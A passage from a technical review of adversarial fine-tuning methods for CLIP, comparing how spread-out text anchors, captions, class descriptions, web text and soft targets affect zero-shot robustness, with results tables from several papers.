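TeCoA pulls image features towards CLIP's embeddings of the class texts, which lie close together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, compared the embeddings of the 100 class names in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. The average cosine similarity between two classes was 0.70 to 0.78, depending on the CLIP model. For ViT-B/16 it was 0.761, which corresponds to an angle of about 40°. A feature on its anchor is therefore about 20° from the boundary with a typical other class, and the boundaries with similar classes are closer still. Random sentences from Wikipedia also had a high average similarity, so the prompt is not the cause.

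Li and colleagues' remedy, LAAT (language-driven, anchor-based adversarial training), moves the text anchors apart before training starts. It builds on earlier defences whose anchors were as far apart as possible but had no meaning.

### Evenly spread anchors without meaning

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) fixed a centre μ for each class before training, whereas an ordinary classifier learns a weight vector for each class along with the features. They trained the feature z of an image with label y to lie on its class centre, using the loss ½‖z − μ_y‖². The centres, called Max-Mahalanobis centres, all have the same length, and their directions make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. If the space has enough dimensions, every pair among L centres has a cosine of −1/(L−1). Ten classes are then about 96°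 apart, and 100 classes are just over 90° apart.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a network trained this way on clean images kept 24.8% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 3.6% for ordinary cross-entropy and 18.4% for centres placed at random. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that accuracy fell below 0.5% when the attack moved the feature straight towards each wrong centre in turn, so the network was not actually robust. Spacing therefore does not replace adversarial training, though it may improve it. When Pang and colleagues combined the two, robust accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5% with one type of training attack and from 53.9% to 55.0% with another.

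A related method still uses angles but lets the class directions move. In *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) scaled the features and class weights to length 1 and required the correct class to have the highest cosine by a fixed margin. They argue that changing a feature's length does not help an attack, because length cannot change which class scores highest. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the accuracy of standard adversarial training from 51.6% to 57.6% under 500 steps of PGD. Under the most damaging attack for each model, however, accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 52.9%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds two penalties on angles to the same method.

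None of these networks can classify zero-shot. The anchor for "cat" is no closer to the anchor for "dog" than to the one for "truck", so their positions don't show where to put an anchor for a new class such as "fox". Text anchors provide that information, which is why Li and colleagues wanted to use them.

### Why CLIP's texts train badly as they stand

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard small image network, on CIFAR-100 with ten-step attacks at 8/255. They trained it to maximise the cosine similarity between each adversarial feature and the anchor for its class. The network learned normally with Max-Mahalanobis anchors. With CLIP text anchors, accuracy rose slowly and was still far lower than with Max-Mahalanobis anchors after 200 passes over the data.

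Li and colleagues blame the short distance to the boundary. When anchors are close together, the objective also gives most of its reward to an encoder that can't tell classes apart. If 100 anchors have an average cosine of 0.761 with one another, a vector at the centre of the cluster has an average cosine of about 0.87 with them. An encoder that gave every image this same feature would therefore score 0.87 out of a possible 1. Evenly spread anchors prevent this because they cancel out when added together, so any single feature has an average cosine of zero with them.

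### The expansion algorithm

LAAT treats the text anchors as points on a sphere, crowded around one spot. It moves that spot to the north pole, stretches every anchor's distance from the pole, and moves everything back. In full, for anchors a₁ to a_N of length 1:

1. Compute the centre v = Σaᵢ / ‖Σaᵢ‖.
2. Find a rotation R that takes v to the pole (1, 0, …, 0), and apply it to every anchor.
3. Measure each anchor's polar angle φᵢ, its angle from the pole, which is the arccosine of its first coordinate. Call the largest one φ₀.
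4. Replace each polar angle with φᵢ′ = 90° · φᵢ/φ₀. The new first coordinate is cos φᵢ′, and all other coordinates are multiplied by sin φᵢ′ / sin φᵢ.
5. Apply the inverse rotation.

If the largest polar angle is 30°, every polar angle triples. The table shows two anchors in three dimensions, with the other anchors placed so that the cluster's centre is at the pole.

| | Anchor A | Anchor B |
|---|---|---|
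| Polar angle before | 15° | 30° |
| Coordinates before | (0.966, 0.259, 0) | (0.866, 0, 0.5) |
| Polar angle after | 45° | 90° |
| Multiplier for the other coordinates | 2.73 | 2 |
| Coordinates after | (0.707, 0.707, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

The angle between A and B grows from about 33° to 90°. The stretching stops at the equator because anchors pushed past it would get closer to each other on the far side of the sphere.

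On CIFAR-100, the algorithm lowered the average cosine between ViT-B/16 anchors from 0.761 to 0.195, which corresponds to an increase in angle from about 40° to 79°. The distance from an anchor to a typical boundary therefore grew from about 20° to 39°. The average cosine for the other four CLIP models fell to between 0.199 and 0.253. The ResNet-18 reached nearly the same robust accuracy with the stretched anchors as with Max-Mahalanobis anchors.

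To handle new classes, the user encodes the class names with the text encoder and applies the same expansion, keeping φ₀ from the training classes. A new text that lies further from the centre than any training text therefore lands beyond the equator.

### Training with the stretched anchors

In its final form, LAAT replaces the plain cosine objective with a main loss L₁, called alignment cross-entropy, which is TeCoA's loss with the stretched anchors and a temperature of 1. Cross-entropy only requires the feature to be closer to its own anchor than to the others, whereas the plain cosine objective requires it to be as close as possible to its anchor. A second term, the smoothness loss L₂ = −f(x)·f(z), decreases as the clean image's feature f(x) and the attacked image's feature f(z), both scaled to length 1, become more similar. It resembles clean-feature matching, except that both features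 come from the encoder in training rather than from a frozen original. The total loss is L₁ + 3L₂, and the training attack maximises only L₁.

Li and colleagues tested the parts on CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100 with 64 classes for training and 20 unseen classes for testing. They trained a small four-layer network at 8/255 and evaluated it on 2,000 tasks, each with five unseen classes, so guessing would score 20%. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

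| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original anchors, cosine objective | 41.9 | 27.9 |
| Stretched anchors, cosine objective | 47.0 | 32.7 |
| Stretched anchors, cross-entropy | 54.0 | 37.7 |
| Stretched anchors, cross-entropy and smoothness | 55.6 | 40.1 |

Each addition helped, both on clean images and under attack. AutoAttack lowered the final figure to 36.5%. The best earlier method for few-shot learning, which uses one example image of each new class, scored 38.0% under the same PGD attack. LAAT uses no example images but is given the names of the new classes, so Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two.

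The temperature and the smoothness loss both had a large effect on robust accuracy. It was only 35.2% at CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, while temperatures of 0.5 and 1 worked equally well. Li and colleagues also replaced the smoothness loss with TRADES, and robust accuracy was then at most 25.0%. TRADES trains the classification loss on clean images and makes the class probabilities of attacked images match those of the clean ones.

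The ablation has no run with cross-entropy and the original anchors, so it doesn't show how much stretching matters once cross-entropy is used. There is reason to expect a smaller effect, because cross-entropy depends only on differences between cosines, and any direction the anchors share cancels out. If all anchors had the same polar angle, stretching would multiply every difference by the same number, which would lower the temperature but leave the boundaries between classes unchanged. Real anchors have different polar angles, so their boundaries do move, but by less than the increase from 20° to 39° suggests.

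That inference also assumes that features sit on their anchors. Under the cosine objective, the average cosine between a feature and its correct stretched anchor was 0.455. Cross-entropy lowered it to 0.205, an angle of about 78°, and accuracy rose. So the half-angle is a good guide to training with the plain cosine objective but a poor guide to the finished method.

### Do the anchors need meaning?

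Li and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-FS network with Max-Mahalanobis anchors. This version could not classify unseen classes by name, so they gave it one example image of each class. It reached 32.8% robust accuracy. Without any examples, LAAT reached between 38.0% and 40.1% across five CLIP text encoders. When LAAT blended one example image of each class with the text anchor, it reached 42.7%.

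They then asked whether encoders that keep related classes together make better anchors. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into groups of five, such as fruit and vegetables. For ViT-B/16, the nearest text to "apple" is "sweet pepper", followed by "pear", but "orange" is only 27th. ViT-B/16 scored highest of the five encoders (61.4%) on a measure of how often members of a group are among each other's nearest texts, and it also gave the highest robust accuracy. RN50x16 was lowest on both. The encoders in between do not all follow this pattern. ViT-B/32 keeps groups together much better than RN50x4 (60.6% against 54.6%) but gave slightly lower robust accuracy. Five encoders whose results span two percentage points are weak evidence that better grouping gives more robustness. The comparison with Max-Mahalanobis anchors is stronger evidence that texts carry useful information, although one example image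 may just be a worse guide to a class than its name.

### The ImageNet test at 8/255

For a more practical test, Li and colleagues trained two larger models on ImageNet and tested them on ten other datasets. These datasets include many kinds of object that ImageNet covers and some that it doesn't, such as statues and blue whales. The attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255, four times the budget in most of the comparisons between TeCoA and FARE. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with all models trained at 8/255.

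| Dataset | Classes | TeCoA, ViT-B/32 | LAAT, ViT-B/32 | LAAT, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 1.5 | 41.1 | 49.4 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 101 | 3.0 | 34.4 | 37.9 |
| aPY (objects) | 32 | 5.3 | 24.3 | 35.0 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 37 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 28.8 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 50 | 1.5 | 23.3 | 26.2 |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 257 | 2.4 | 21.4 | 24.0 |
| COCO objects | 80 | 1.3 | 18.6 | 20.6 |
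| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| SUN (scenes) | 397 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

LAAT's robustness transfers well to everyday objects and animals but hardly at all to textures, where guessing would score 2.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that it transfers less well to textures and scenes because they differ too much from ImageNet's classes, and to CIFAR-100 because its 32-by-32-pixel images are too small.

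The gap between LAAT and TeCoA is very large, but the anchors may not explain all of it because the methods also differ in other ways. TeCoA fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder, and Li and colleagues ran it with its released code. LAAT uses CLIP only to encode the texts and trains an image model with a recipe others had designed for robust vision transformers. Raising TeCoA's training budget from 1/255 to 8/255 only moved its STL10 result from 1.0% to 1.5%, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself had failed. TeCoA did far better at 4/255 when Schlarmann and colleagues trained it with better settings and a larger model.

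TeCoA also did better in a separate test at half the attack budget. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), it kept 24.1% accuracy on STL10 under PGD at 4/255 when trained at 1/255, and 31.9% when trained at 4/255. The original CLIP kept 0.04%. TeCoA's near-zero scores are therefore specific to one training setup and one very large attack budget.

LAAT's figures may be somewhat too high. Its ImageNet models were trained against only two-step attacks, which can leave a model weak against more thorough ones, and the ten-dataset results do not include AutoAttack. Sampling error in the test images matters much less. Li and colleagues drew 100 images per class, so STL10's ten classes gave about 1,000 images and a margin of error of roughly three points, compared with a gap of 40 points.

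### TIMA: spreading texts during training

Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran a more even comparison in *TIMA*. They fine-tuned the same ViT-B/32 with each method on TinyImageNet, using two-step attacks at 1/255, and tested on 14 datasets with PGD. TIMA, short for text-image mutual awareness, is their own method. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
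| Original CLIP | 67.8 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| TeCoA | 53.8 | 28.0 | 8.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 56.2 | 29.9 | 5.4 |
| LAAT | 47.8 | 26.1 | 11.7 |
| TIMA | 59.3 | 32.7 | 21.7 |

When both methods are trained the same way, LAAT's lead over TeCoA at 8/255 shrinks to about three points, and LAAT does worse at 1/255 and on clean images. Most of its lead in the ImageNet test therefore probably came from differences in training, although brief fine-tuning at 1/255 may not suit LAAT, which Li and colleagues designed for training at 8/255.

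But the column for 8/255 is unreliable. The undefended CLIP kept 31.4% accuracy on STL10 at that budget, while *Diversifying Counterattacks* measured almost zero at half of it. On Food101, CLIP's accuracy rose from 4.0% at 1/255 to 10.1% at 8/255. An attacker with a larger budget can still use the smaller changes, so a well-run attack cannot do worse. The PGD attack evidently missed many changes that would have worked, and the true robust accuracy of all five models at 8/255 may be much lower.

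TIMA changes both sides of the comparison. On the text side, it tunes the text embeddings during training, so they are not strictly anchors. One part of the loss pushes them apart by adding 1/(1 + d²) for each pair, where d is the distance between the two embeddings. A pair with a cosine of 0.761 adds 0.68, and a pair at 0.195 adds 0.38. The other part, a KL divergence, limits how far the embeddings can move apart by keeping the class probabilities for clean images close to those computed with CLIP's original text embeddings.

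On the image side, TIMA requires the image feature's cosine with the correct class text to exceed its cosine with each wrong class text by a margin. If the original CLIP finds the wrong class plausible for the image, the margin is m(1 − s), where m is 0.1 and s is the cosine between the two class texts. This gives a margin of 0.01 when s = 0.9 and 0.03 when s = 0.7. For all other wrong classes, the margin is 0.1. Ma and colleagues describe the margin as larger for more similar classes, but their formulas make it smaller. The smaller margin is also more workable, because no feature can have very different cosines with two nearly identical texts.

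The ablation allows a rough comparison of the two parts. Its results are accuracies in percent under PGD at 8/255, so the warning about the weak attack applies to them too.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 7.1 | 4.0 | 40.9 | 1.9 |
| TeCoA with spread texts | 23.6 | 14.1 | 49.0 | 5.6 |
| TeCoA with margins | 31.6 | 17.4 | 67.1 | 12.8 |
| TIMA (both) | 32.5 | 14.4 | 73.8 | 10.2 |

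Spreading the texts apart helped on all four datasets, which is some evidence that spacing can matter even with cross-entropy. Margins alone helped more, and adding spread texts to the margins improved results on two datasets and worsened them on the other two. Ma and colleagues also trained TIMA on clean images only and measured 11.7% robust accuracy at 1/255, against 0.9% for TeCoA trained the same way. The failure of the Max-Mahalanobis defence is a reason to doubt this result until someone tests TIMA with an attack aimed at its own loss.

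### What spreading costs in meaning

Li and colleagues' claim that close anchors remain close after expansion is roughly true, but the order of neighbours can change because the algorithm stretches distances from the pole more than distances around it. For example, if texts A and B both have a polar angle of 30° and are 35° apart in longitude, they are about 17° from each other. Text C has A's longitude and a polar angle of 15°, so it is 15° from A and is A's nearest neighbour. Tripling the polar angles, as in the worked example, puts A 45° from C but only 35° from B, so B becomes A's nearest neighbour.

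Ma and colleagues compared the similarities between CIFAR-10's classes before and after LAAT and found that it disturbed the similarity between natural pairs such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. In their comparison, accuracy on clean images fell most where classes differ in small details. On the pet breeds in Oxford Pets, clean accuracy was 85.8% for the original CLIP, 75.3% for TeCoA and 51.2% for LAAT. On flower species, the figures were 65.0%, 40.8% and 29.7%. TIMA's text loss avoided most of this drop. Adding it to TeCoA changed clean accuracy by less than a percentage point on each of the four datasets in the ablation.

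Stretching the anchors also makes the encoder incompatible with other software built on CLIP. Every text must go through the same expansion before being compared with an image, and LLaVA's language model, which was trained on CLIP's original features, would need retraining.

Researchers also spread class texts apart to improve calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *O-TPT* (2025) adjusts the prompt for each test image so that the class texts are close to right angles with one another. They cannot all be at right angles when there are more classes than dimensions, since 512 dimensions allow only 512 such directions. *A-TPT* (2025) instead makes the smallest angle between any two texts as large as possible, the same rule that produced the Max-Mahalanobis centres. Neither method trains the image encoder to resist attacks.

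Some newer defences use the relations between classes instead of discarding them. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) trains images to match texts at several levels, such as a class and the broader category above it, and adds penalties that keep the image features of a class from collapsing onto its text. TRAG keeps CLIP's text features fixed and restricts how image features may move. In tests at a perturbation size of 2/255, Cui and colleagues found that TRAG beat the other fine-tuned methods on both clean and robust accuracy, even when its penalty used only the ten class names of CIFAR-10.

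## Choosing what the text says: class names, captions or soft scores

The anchor for "a photo of a dog" is the same for every dog, whatever its colour or location. Training towards it rewards an encoder only for separating dogs from the other classes on the list. Researchers have replaced the class name with captions, several descriptions of each class, text from the web, and the original model's scores over a list of texts. In the experiments that come closest to changing only the text, these replacements raise average robust accuracy by about one to seven points.

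### What an attack on a class name misses

In adversarial training, the text determines both the encoder's target and the attacked images it trains on. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* compared several training attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a caption of about 50 words written by InternVL-2.5, a vision-language model. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the attacked image's feature and three references.

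| What the attack moves the feature away from | Clean feature | Class text | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Class text (as in TeCoA) | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| Clean feature (as in FARE) | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Caption | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Clean feature and class text | 0.404 | 0.099 | 0.155 |
| Clean feature and caption | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

TeCoA's attack removes more than half of the image's similarity to the class text but only about a third of its similarity to the caption. Training an encoder on such images therefore does less to protect the rest of the picture's content. FARE's attack uses no text and lowers both similarities by 40 to 50%. Adding the caption to FARE's attack lowers the caption similarity much further and leaves the class-text similarity about the same.

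### Captions that steer the attack

The method in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, called QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), trains on the last attack in that table. Its loss for an image x with caption t is

L = ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖² − λ log [ exp(cos(f(z), t)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(z), tⱼ)/τ) ]

where z is the attacked image, f₀ is the frozen original encoder, the tⱼ are all the captions in the batch, and λ is 10. The attack maximises this loss and the training step minimises it. DAFT also combines a caption with the clean feature, but it compares the attacked image with only one wrong caption, whereas QT-AFT uses the other 127 in the batch. The captions stop at about 50 words because CLIP's text encoder can read only 77 tokens, the words and word pieces into which it splits a text.

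The experiments used ViT-B/16, a CLIP model that needs more compute than ViT-B/32 and less than ViT-L/14. It was fine-tuned on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, then tested with AutoAttack at the same budget on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the middle columns are averages over 16 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Training target | Others, clean | Others, robust | ImageNet, robust |
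|---|---|---|---|
| Class name (TeCoA) | 43.3 | 21.8 | 32.8 |
| Clean feature (FARE) | 50.3 | 22.4 | 20.0 |
| Clean feature and class name | 49.7 | 23.3 | 26.9 |
| Clean feature and shorter captions | 50.9 | 24.7 | 20.5 |
| Clean feature and full captions (QT-AFT) | 51.6 | 25.8 | 19.6 |

Replacing class names with full captions, while keeping the clean-feature term, raised robust accuracy on the other datasets by 2.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.9. But it lowered robust accuracy on ImageNet by more than seven points, so class names are better for a classifier that will be used only on the training classes.

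A smaller captioning model produced the shorter captions, but both sets had equal CLIP similarity to their images, so the advantage of the longer captions probably comes from their extra details.

Further runs removed or rearranged words in the captions:

| Captions | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 51.6 | 25.8 |
| Nouns only | 51.1 | 25.6 |
| No function words, such as "on" and "the" | 50.7 | 24.9 |
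| No adjectives or adverbs | 51.1 | 24.3 |
| Words in random order | 49.9 | 24.0 |
| No nouns | 49.9 | 23.2 |

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* concludes that adjectives and adverbs improve robustness because they describe properties, such as colour and shape, that many classes share. This is hard to reconcile with the nouns-only captions, which also have no adjectives or adverbs but scored 1.3 points higher than captions that lacked only those words. Differences of about a point may be chance variation between training runs. The results do suggest that most of the benefit comes from naming the many things in a picture. Texture recognition was an exception. Robust accuracy on that dataset, whose class names are adjectives, rose from 14.6% to 20.8% when the captions had no nouns.

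On the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT had higher clean accuracy than FARE (57.2% against 54.5%) but lower robust accuracy (24.7% against 25.5%). The robust result depends on PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. Without it, QT-AFT has the higher robust accuracy (24.3% against 23.5%). FARE scored exactly 48.0% on PCAM for both clean and attacked images, which suggests it gave nearly every image the same answer.

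### Several descriptions of each class

Another option, which takes less work, is to describe each class instead of each image. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed that an attack that lowers an image's similarity to one sentence may not lower its similarity to another. They attacked images from six ImageNet animal classes to lower their similarity to "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and every attack succeeded. When they compared the attacked images with richer descriptions, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill", only 64.8% of the attacks lowered the similarity. The share fell to 28.6% when they also compared the descriptions with separate patches of the image. Some attacks made an image match its correct class better.

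The test shows that attacks on a single sentence are poor training material for an encoder that users will query with different wording. This doesn't make richer descriptions a defence in themselves, because an attacker who knows about them can attack them directly. The test also measured similarity to the correct class rather than counting wrong answers.

SAFT, their method, prepares its texts in three steps:

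1. A language model answers the question "What does a {label} look like?" several times for each class. A variant shows GPT-4o-mini five pictures of the class and asks for its general and distinctive appearance.
2. CLIP's text encoder compares each answer with the class name, and SAFT keeps the five closest. This is meant to remove false descriptions.
3. The attack lowers the average cosine similarity between the image and the five descriptions, and the training step raises it.

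The average in step 3 is simpler than it looks. If u is the image feature scaled to length 1, and t₁ to t₅ are the text embeddings scaled the same way, then

(1/5) Σₖ cos(f(z), tₖ) = u · (t₁ + … + t₅)/5

so the five descriptions act as a single anchor at their mean. An attack can lower the average while raising the similarity to one of the descriptions. SAFT therefore moves the anchor to a more representative place, but it doesn't require the image to match every description.

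Zhang and colleagues combined these texts with the loss of an earlier method, TGA-ZSR, which Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) introduced in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*. TGA-ZSR keeps the class name but also uses it to mark the parts of the image that matter. The embedding of the correct class name gives each patch of the image a weight, and the weights form an attention map. In outline, the loss is

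L = L_TeCoA + α·D(A(z), A₀(x)) + β·D(A(x), A₀(x))

where A is the map from the encoder in training, A₀ is the map from the original CLIP, and D measures the difference between two maps. The α term keeps the encoder's attention in the right place when the image is under attack, and the β term does the same for clean images. The clean-image map of the original model thus serves as a second fixed target, one that records where the dog is as well as that there is one.

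Because SAFT uses the same loss, comparing it with TGA-ZSR comes close to isolating the effect of the descriptions. Zhang and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet at 1/255 and averaged the results over 15 other datasets:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.1 | 26.0 | 23.6 |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| SAFT | 55.3 | 35.4 | 30.1 |

The descriptions raise accuracy by 3.9 points under PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. The smaller gain is the better estimate, since AutoAttack found many successful attacks that PGD missed. Step 2 also seems to matter. Without it, accuracy under PGD fell from 35.4% to 33.6%, although the standard deviation across three runs was about one point.

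SAFT also beat TGA-ZSR with 12 sentence templates that neither had used in training. Its lead on three datasets was 6.4 points with the training template and at most 7.0 with the new ones. SAFT's encoder is therefore more robust with every template, but there is little sign that it helps more when the wording is unfamiliar.

For ViT-L/14, Zhang and colleagues report that SAFT's robust accuracy is ten points higher than FARE's. However, on three of the 15 datasets, SAFT's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy to two decimal places. This is very unlikely if the attack was working, so the size of the lead is doubtful.

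### Text from the web

CLIP originally learned from images and the text that accompanied them online. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of data for adversarial fine-tuning. Its method, AdvFLYP, trains on one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with their texts. The main loss is CLIP's own contrastive loss, computed from image to text and from text to image, with attacked images in place of clean ones and 256 pairs in each batch. Each image also serves as a wrong answer for the other 255 texts in its batch, so changing one image affects the loss for all of them. The attack therefore optimises the whole batch together.

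A stronger version adds two kinds of regularisation, which means extra terms that limit how far training changes the encoder:

- The *feature term* penalises the distance from the attacked image's feature to two references. One is the original CLIP's feature for the same attacked image, and the other is the new encoder's feature for the clean image.
- The *logit term* makes the same two comparisons as PMG-AFT, between probabilities over the texts in the batch. A logit is the score that a model gives an answer before converting its scores into probabilities.

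Xing and colleagues varied the data, the loss and these terms separately, all with ViT-B/32 at 1/255. The table gives averages over 14 datasets, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They did not report average clean accuracy for the captioned version of ImageNet.

| Training data | Loss | Extra terms | Robust | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class names | Cross-entropy (TeCoA) | None | 32.2 | 51.4 |
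| ImageNet, class names | Contrastive | None | 31.2 | 51.7 |
| Web pairs | Contrastive | None | 34.9 | 54.3 |
| ImageNet, class names | Cross-entropy | Both | 33.9 | 54.2 |
| ImageNet, generated captions | Contrastive | Both | 36.9 | – |
| Web pairs | Contrastive | Both | 37.7 | 55.8 |

Changing only the loss brought no gain in robustness. The contrastive loss is a poor fit for class names because it treats every other text in the batch as wrong. With 1,000 equally common classes and batches of 256, more than a fifth of the images share a class with another image in the batch. The loss pushes the features of those images away from a text identical to the correct one.

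With both extra terms, replacing class names with captions on the same ImageNet pictures raised robust accuracy by 3.1 points, and switching to web pairs added another 0.8. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a different text for each image, although Xing and colleagues emphasise the value of data that resembles CLIP's original training set. Web data is also much more plentiful, and both clean and robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of pairs.

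Web data also preserved accuracy better in training without attacks. Fine-tuning CLIP on 100,000 clean ImageNet images lowered its average accuracy from 62.0% to 60.5%, whereas the same number of web pairs left it at 62.1%. As with QT-AFT, AdvFLYP did worse on ImageNet itself, where its robust accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 37.2% for PMG-AFT, which trained on ImageNet's labels.

The two extra terms do different jobs on web data, but not on class names. Each cell gives robust accuracy followed by clean accuracy.

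| Extra terms | Web pairs | ImageNet class names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 / 54.3 | 32.2 / 51.4 |
| Logit | 37.4 / 53.9 | 33.9 / 54.3 |
| Feature | 35.0 / 57.5 | 32.9 / 52.3 |
| Both | 37.7 / 55.8 | 33.9 / 54.2 |

On web pairs, the logit term improves robustness and the feature term improves clean accuracy, but on class names the logit term improves both and makes the feature term unnecessary. Xing and colleagues suggest that attacks on noisy web texts push features further out of place, so training on these attacks damages the encoder unless something limits how far the features move.

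In the same study, training the text encoder along with the image encoder lowered robust accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9% and clean accuracy from 55.8% to 53.8%. This is direct evidence for keeping the text embeddings fixed, at least when attacks change only the images.

### Soft scores from the original model

A text target can also carry more information without any new text. For a photo of a dog, CLIP gives "wolf" a higher score than "truck", and this ranking says something about the picture. TeCoA's label is a hard target, which gives "dog" a probability of 1 and every other class 0. AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning), from Cui and colleagues, replaces it with a soft target, the original model's probabilities for the clean image:

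pⱼ = exp(γ·cos(f₀(x), tⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(γ·cos(f₀(x), tₖ)/τ)

The new encoder computes probabilities qⱼ for the attacked image in the same way but without γ, and the loss is −Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ. The number γ spreads the target probability more evenly across the classes. Cui and colleagues set γ to 0.4 and 1/τ to 180; CLIP itself uses 100 for 1/τ. The method needs a list of class names but no labels.

Suppose the original encoder gives a dog photo cosine similarities of 0.28 to "dog", 0.26 to "wolf" and 0.24 to "truck". CLIP usually multiplies these by 100 before the softmax, which gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. AGFT multiplies them by 0.4 × 180 = 72, which gives a softer target of 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04. The table compares the two losses for three possible outputs on the attacked photo.

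| Output | "dog" | "wolf" | "truck" | Loss, hard target | Loss, soft target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.06 |

The hard target scores A and B equally, although B makes the dog look more like a truck than a wolf. It scores C much higher, even though C has lost the difference between the two wrong classes. The soft target scores A highest. But if the original encoder had mistaken the dog for a wolf, training on the soft target would make the new encoder repeat the mistake, while training on a correct label would not.

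γ also shrinks the differences between cosines. The loss is lowest when q equals p, which happens when each difference is 0.4 times as large as in the original model. In the example, "dog" then leads "wolf" by 0.008 instead of 0.02. Measurements by Cui and colleagues fit this well. The highest cosine for a clean image exceeded the average over all texts by 0.075 in the original CLIP and by 0.029, or 39% as much, with AGFT. Cui and colleagues argue that a robust encoder can't keep the original differences, so forcing it to match them interferes with preserving the ranking. The smaller differences also make AGFT's probabilities much less confident than CLIP's at the same temperature, so software that uses them as confidence scores would have to rescale them.

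Most of AGFT's gain over TeCoA comes from replacing the hard target. With CLIP's own temperature and apparently no softening, AGFT reached 45.1% robust and 61.0% clean accuracy, compared with 38.5% and 56.9% for TeCoA. The final settings raised AGFT's results to 46.6% and 61.4%. Too much softening lowers robust accuracy, because the target then contains little information about which class is correct. At CLIP's temperature, lowering γ to 0.2 cut robust accuracy to 33.3%.

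The main comparison used ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and attacked with the same budget. The table gives averages over 15 datasets, including ImageNet.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 66.2 | 6.2 | – |
| TeCoA | 56.9 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| TGA-ZSR | 55.1 | 40.8 | 39.9 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.2 | 41.7 | 40.1 |
| GLADIATOR | 60.3 | 43.5 | 41.9 |
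| AGFT | 61.4 | 46.6 | 42.8 |

GLADIATOR is a 2025 method that makes image features vary in more directions and adds noise to them during training. Cui and colleagues could not get its code, so they copied its results from the original paper.

AGFT has the best result of the fine-tuned models in each column, but PGD overstates its lead. AGFT's accuracy is 3.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the other methods lose 1.6 points or less, and its lead over GLADIATOR shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.9. The AutoAttack column uses only the suite's two APGD attacks, so the full suite might lower the results further. AGFT's lead over TeCoA is more secure, at 5.8 points under AutoAttack at 1/255 and about 8 points when the budget for both training and attack is 2/255 or 4/255.

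The soft target also preserves more of the original ranking, as intended. Cui and colleagues compared each encoder's five most likely classes with the original CLIP's five for the clean image. They measured overlap as the number of shared classes divided by the number of distinct classes across the two lists. For attacked images, the overlap was 56% for AGFT and 43% for TeCoA.

AGFT's list of class names still limits what it can protect, as its weak captioning results in LLaVA showed. TRAG, released seven months later, keeps the label and uses the text encoder's responses to limit how features move. It beat AGFT on both classification and captioning.

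### Broader categories above each class

A label such as "kit fox" also implies broader categories, or superclasses, such as "canine", "carnivore" and "animal". *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* found that encoders trained with TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE were weak against attacks on the superclass. Many of the attacked images also fooled the encoders on the original classes, especially at larger perturbation budgets. An attack that pushes a fox image towards "vehicle" is likely to make the encoder miss "kit fox" as well.

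The method adds the superclasses to the training loss. For ImageNet they come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific, and for other datasets GPT-4o proposed them and people checked them. The main loss is a weighted sum over the levels of the hierarchy:

L = Σₗ (1 − l/(L_max + 1)) · CE(pˡ, y)

Level 0 is the original class and L_max is 5, so the original class has weight 1 and the broadest category has weight 1/6. CE is the cross-entropy between the correct category y at level l and the model's probabilities pˡ.

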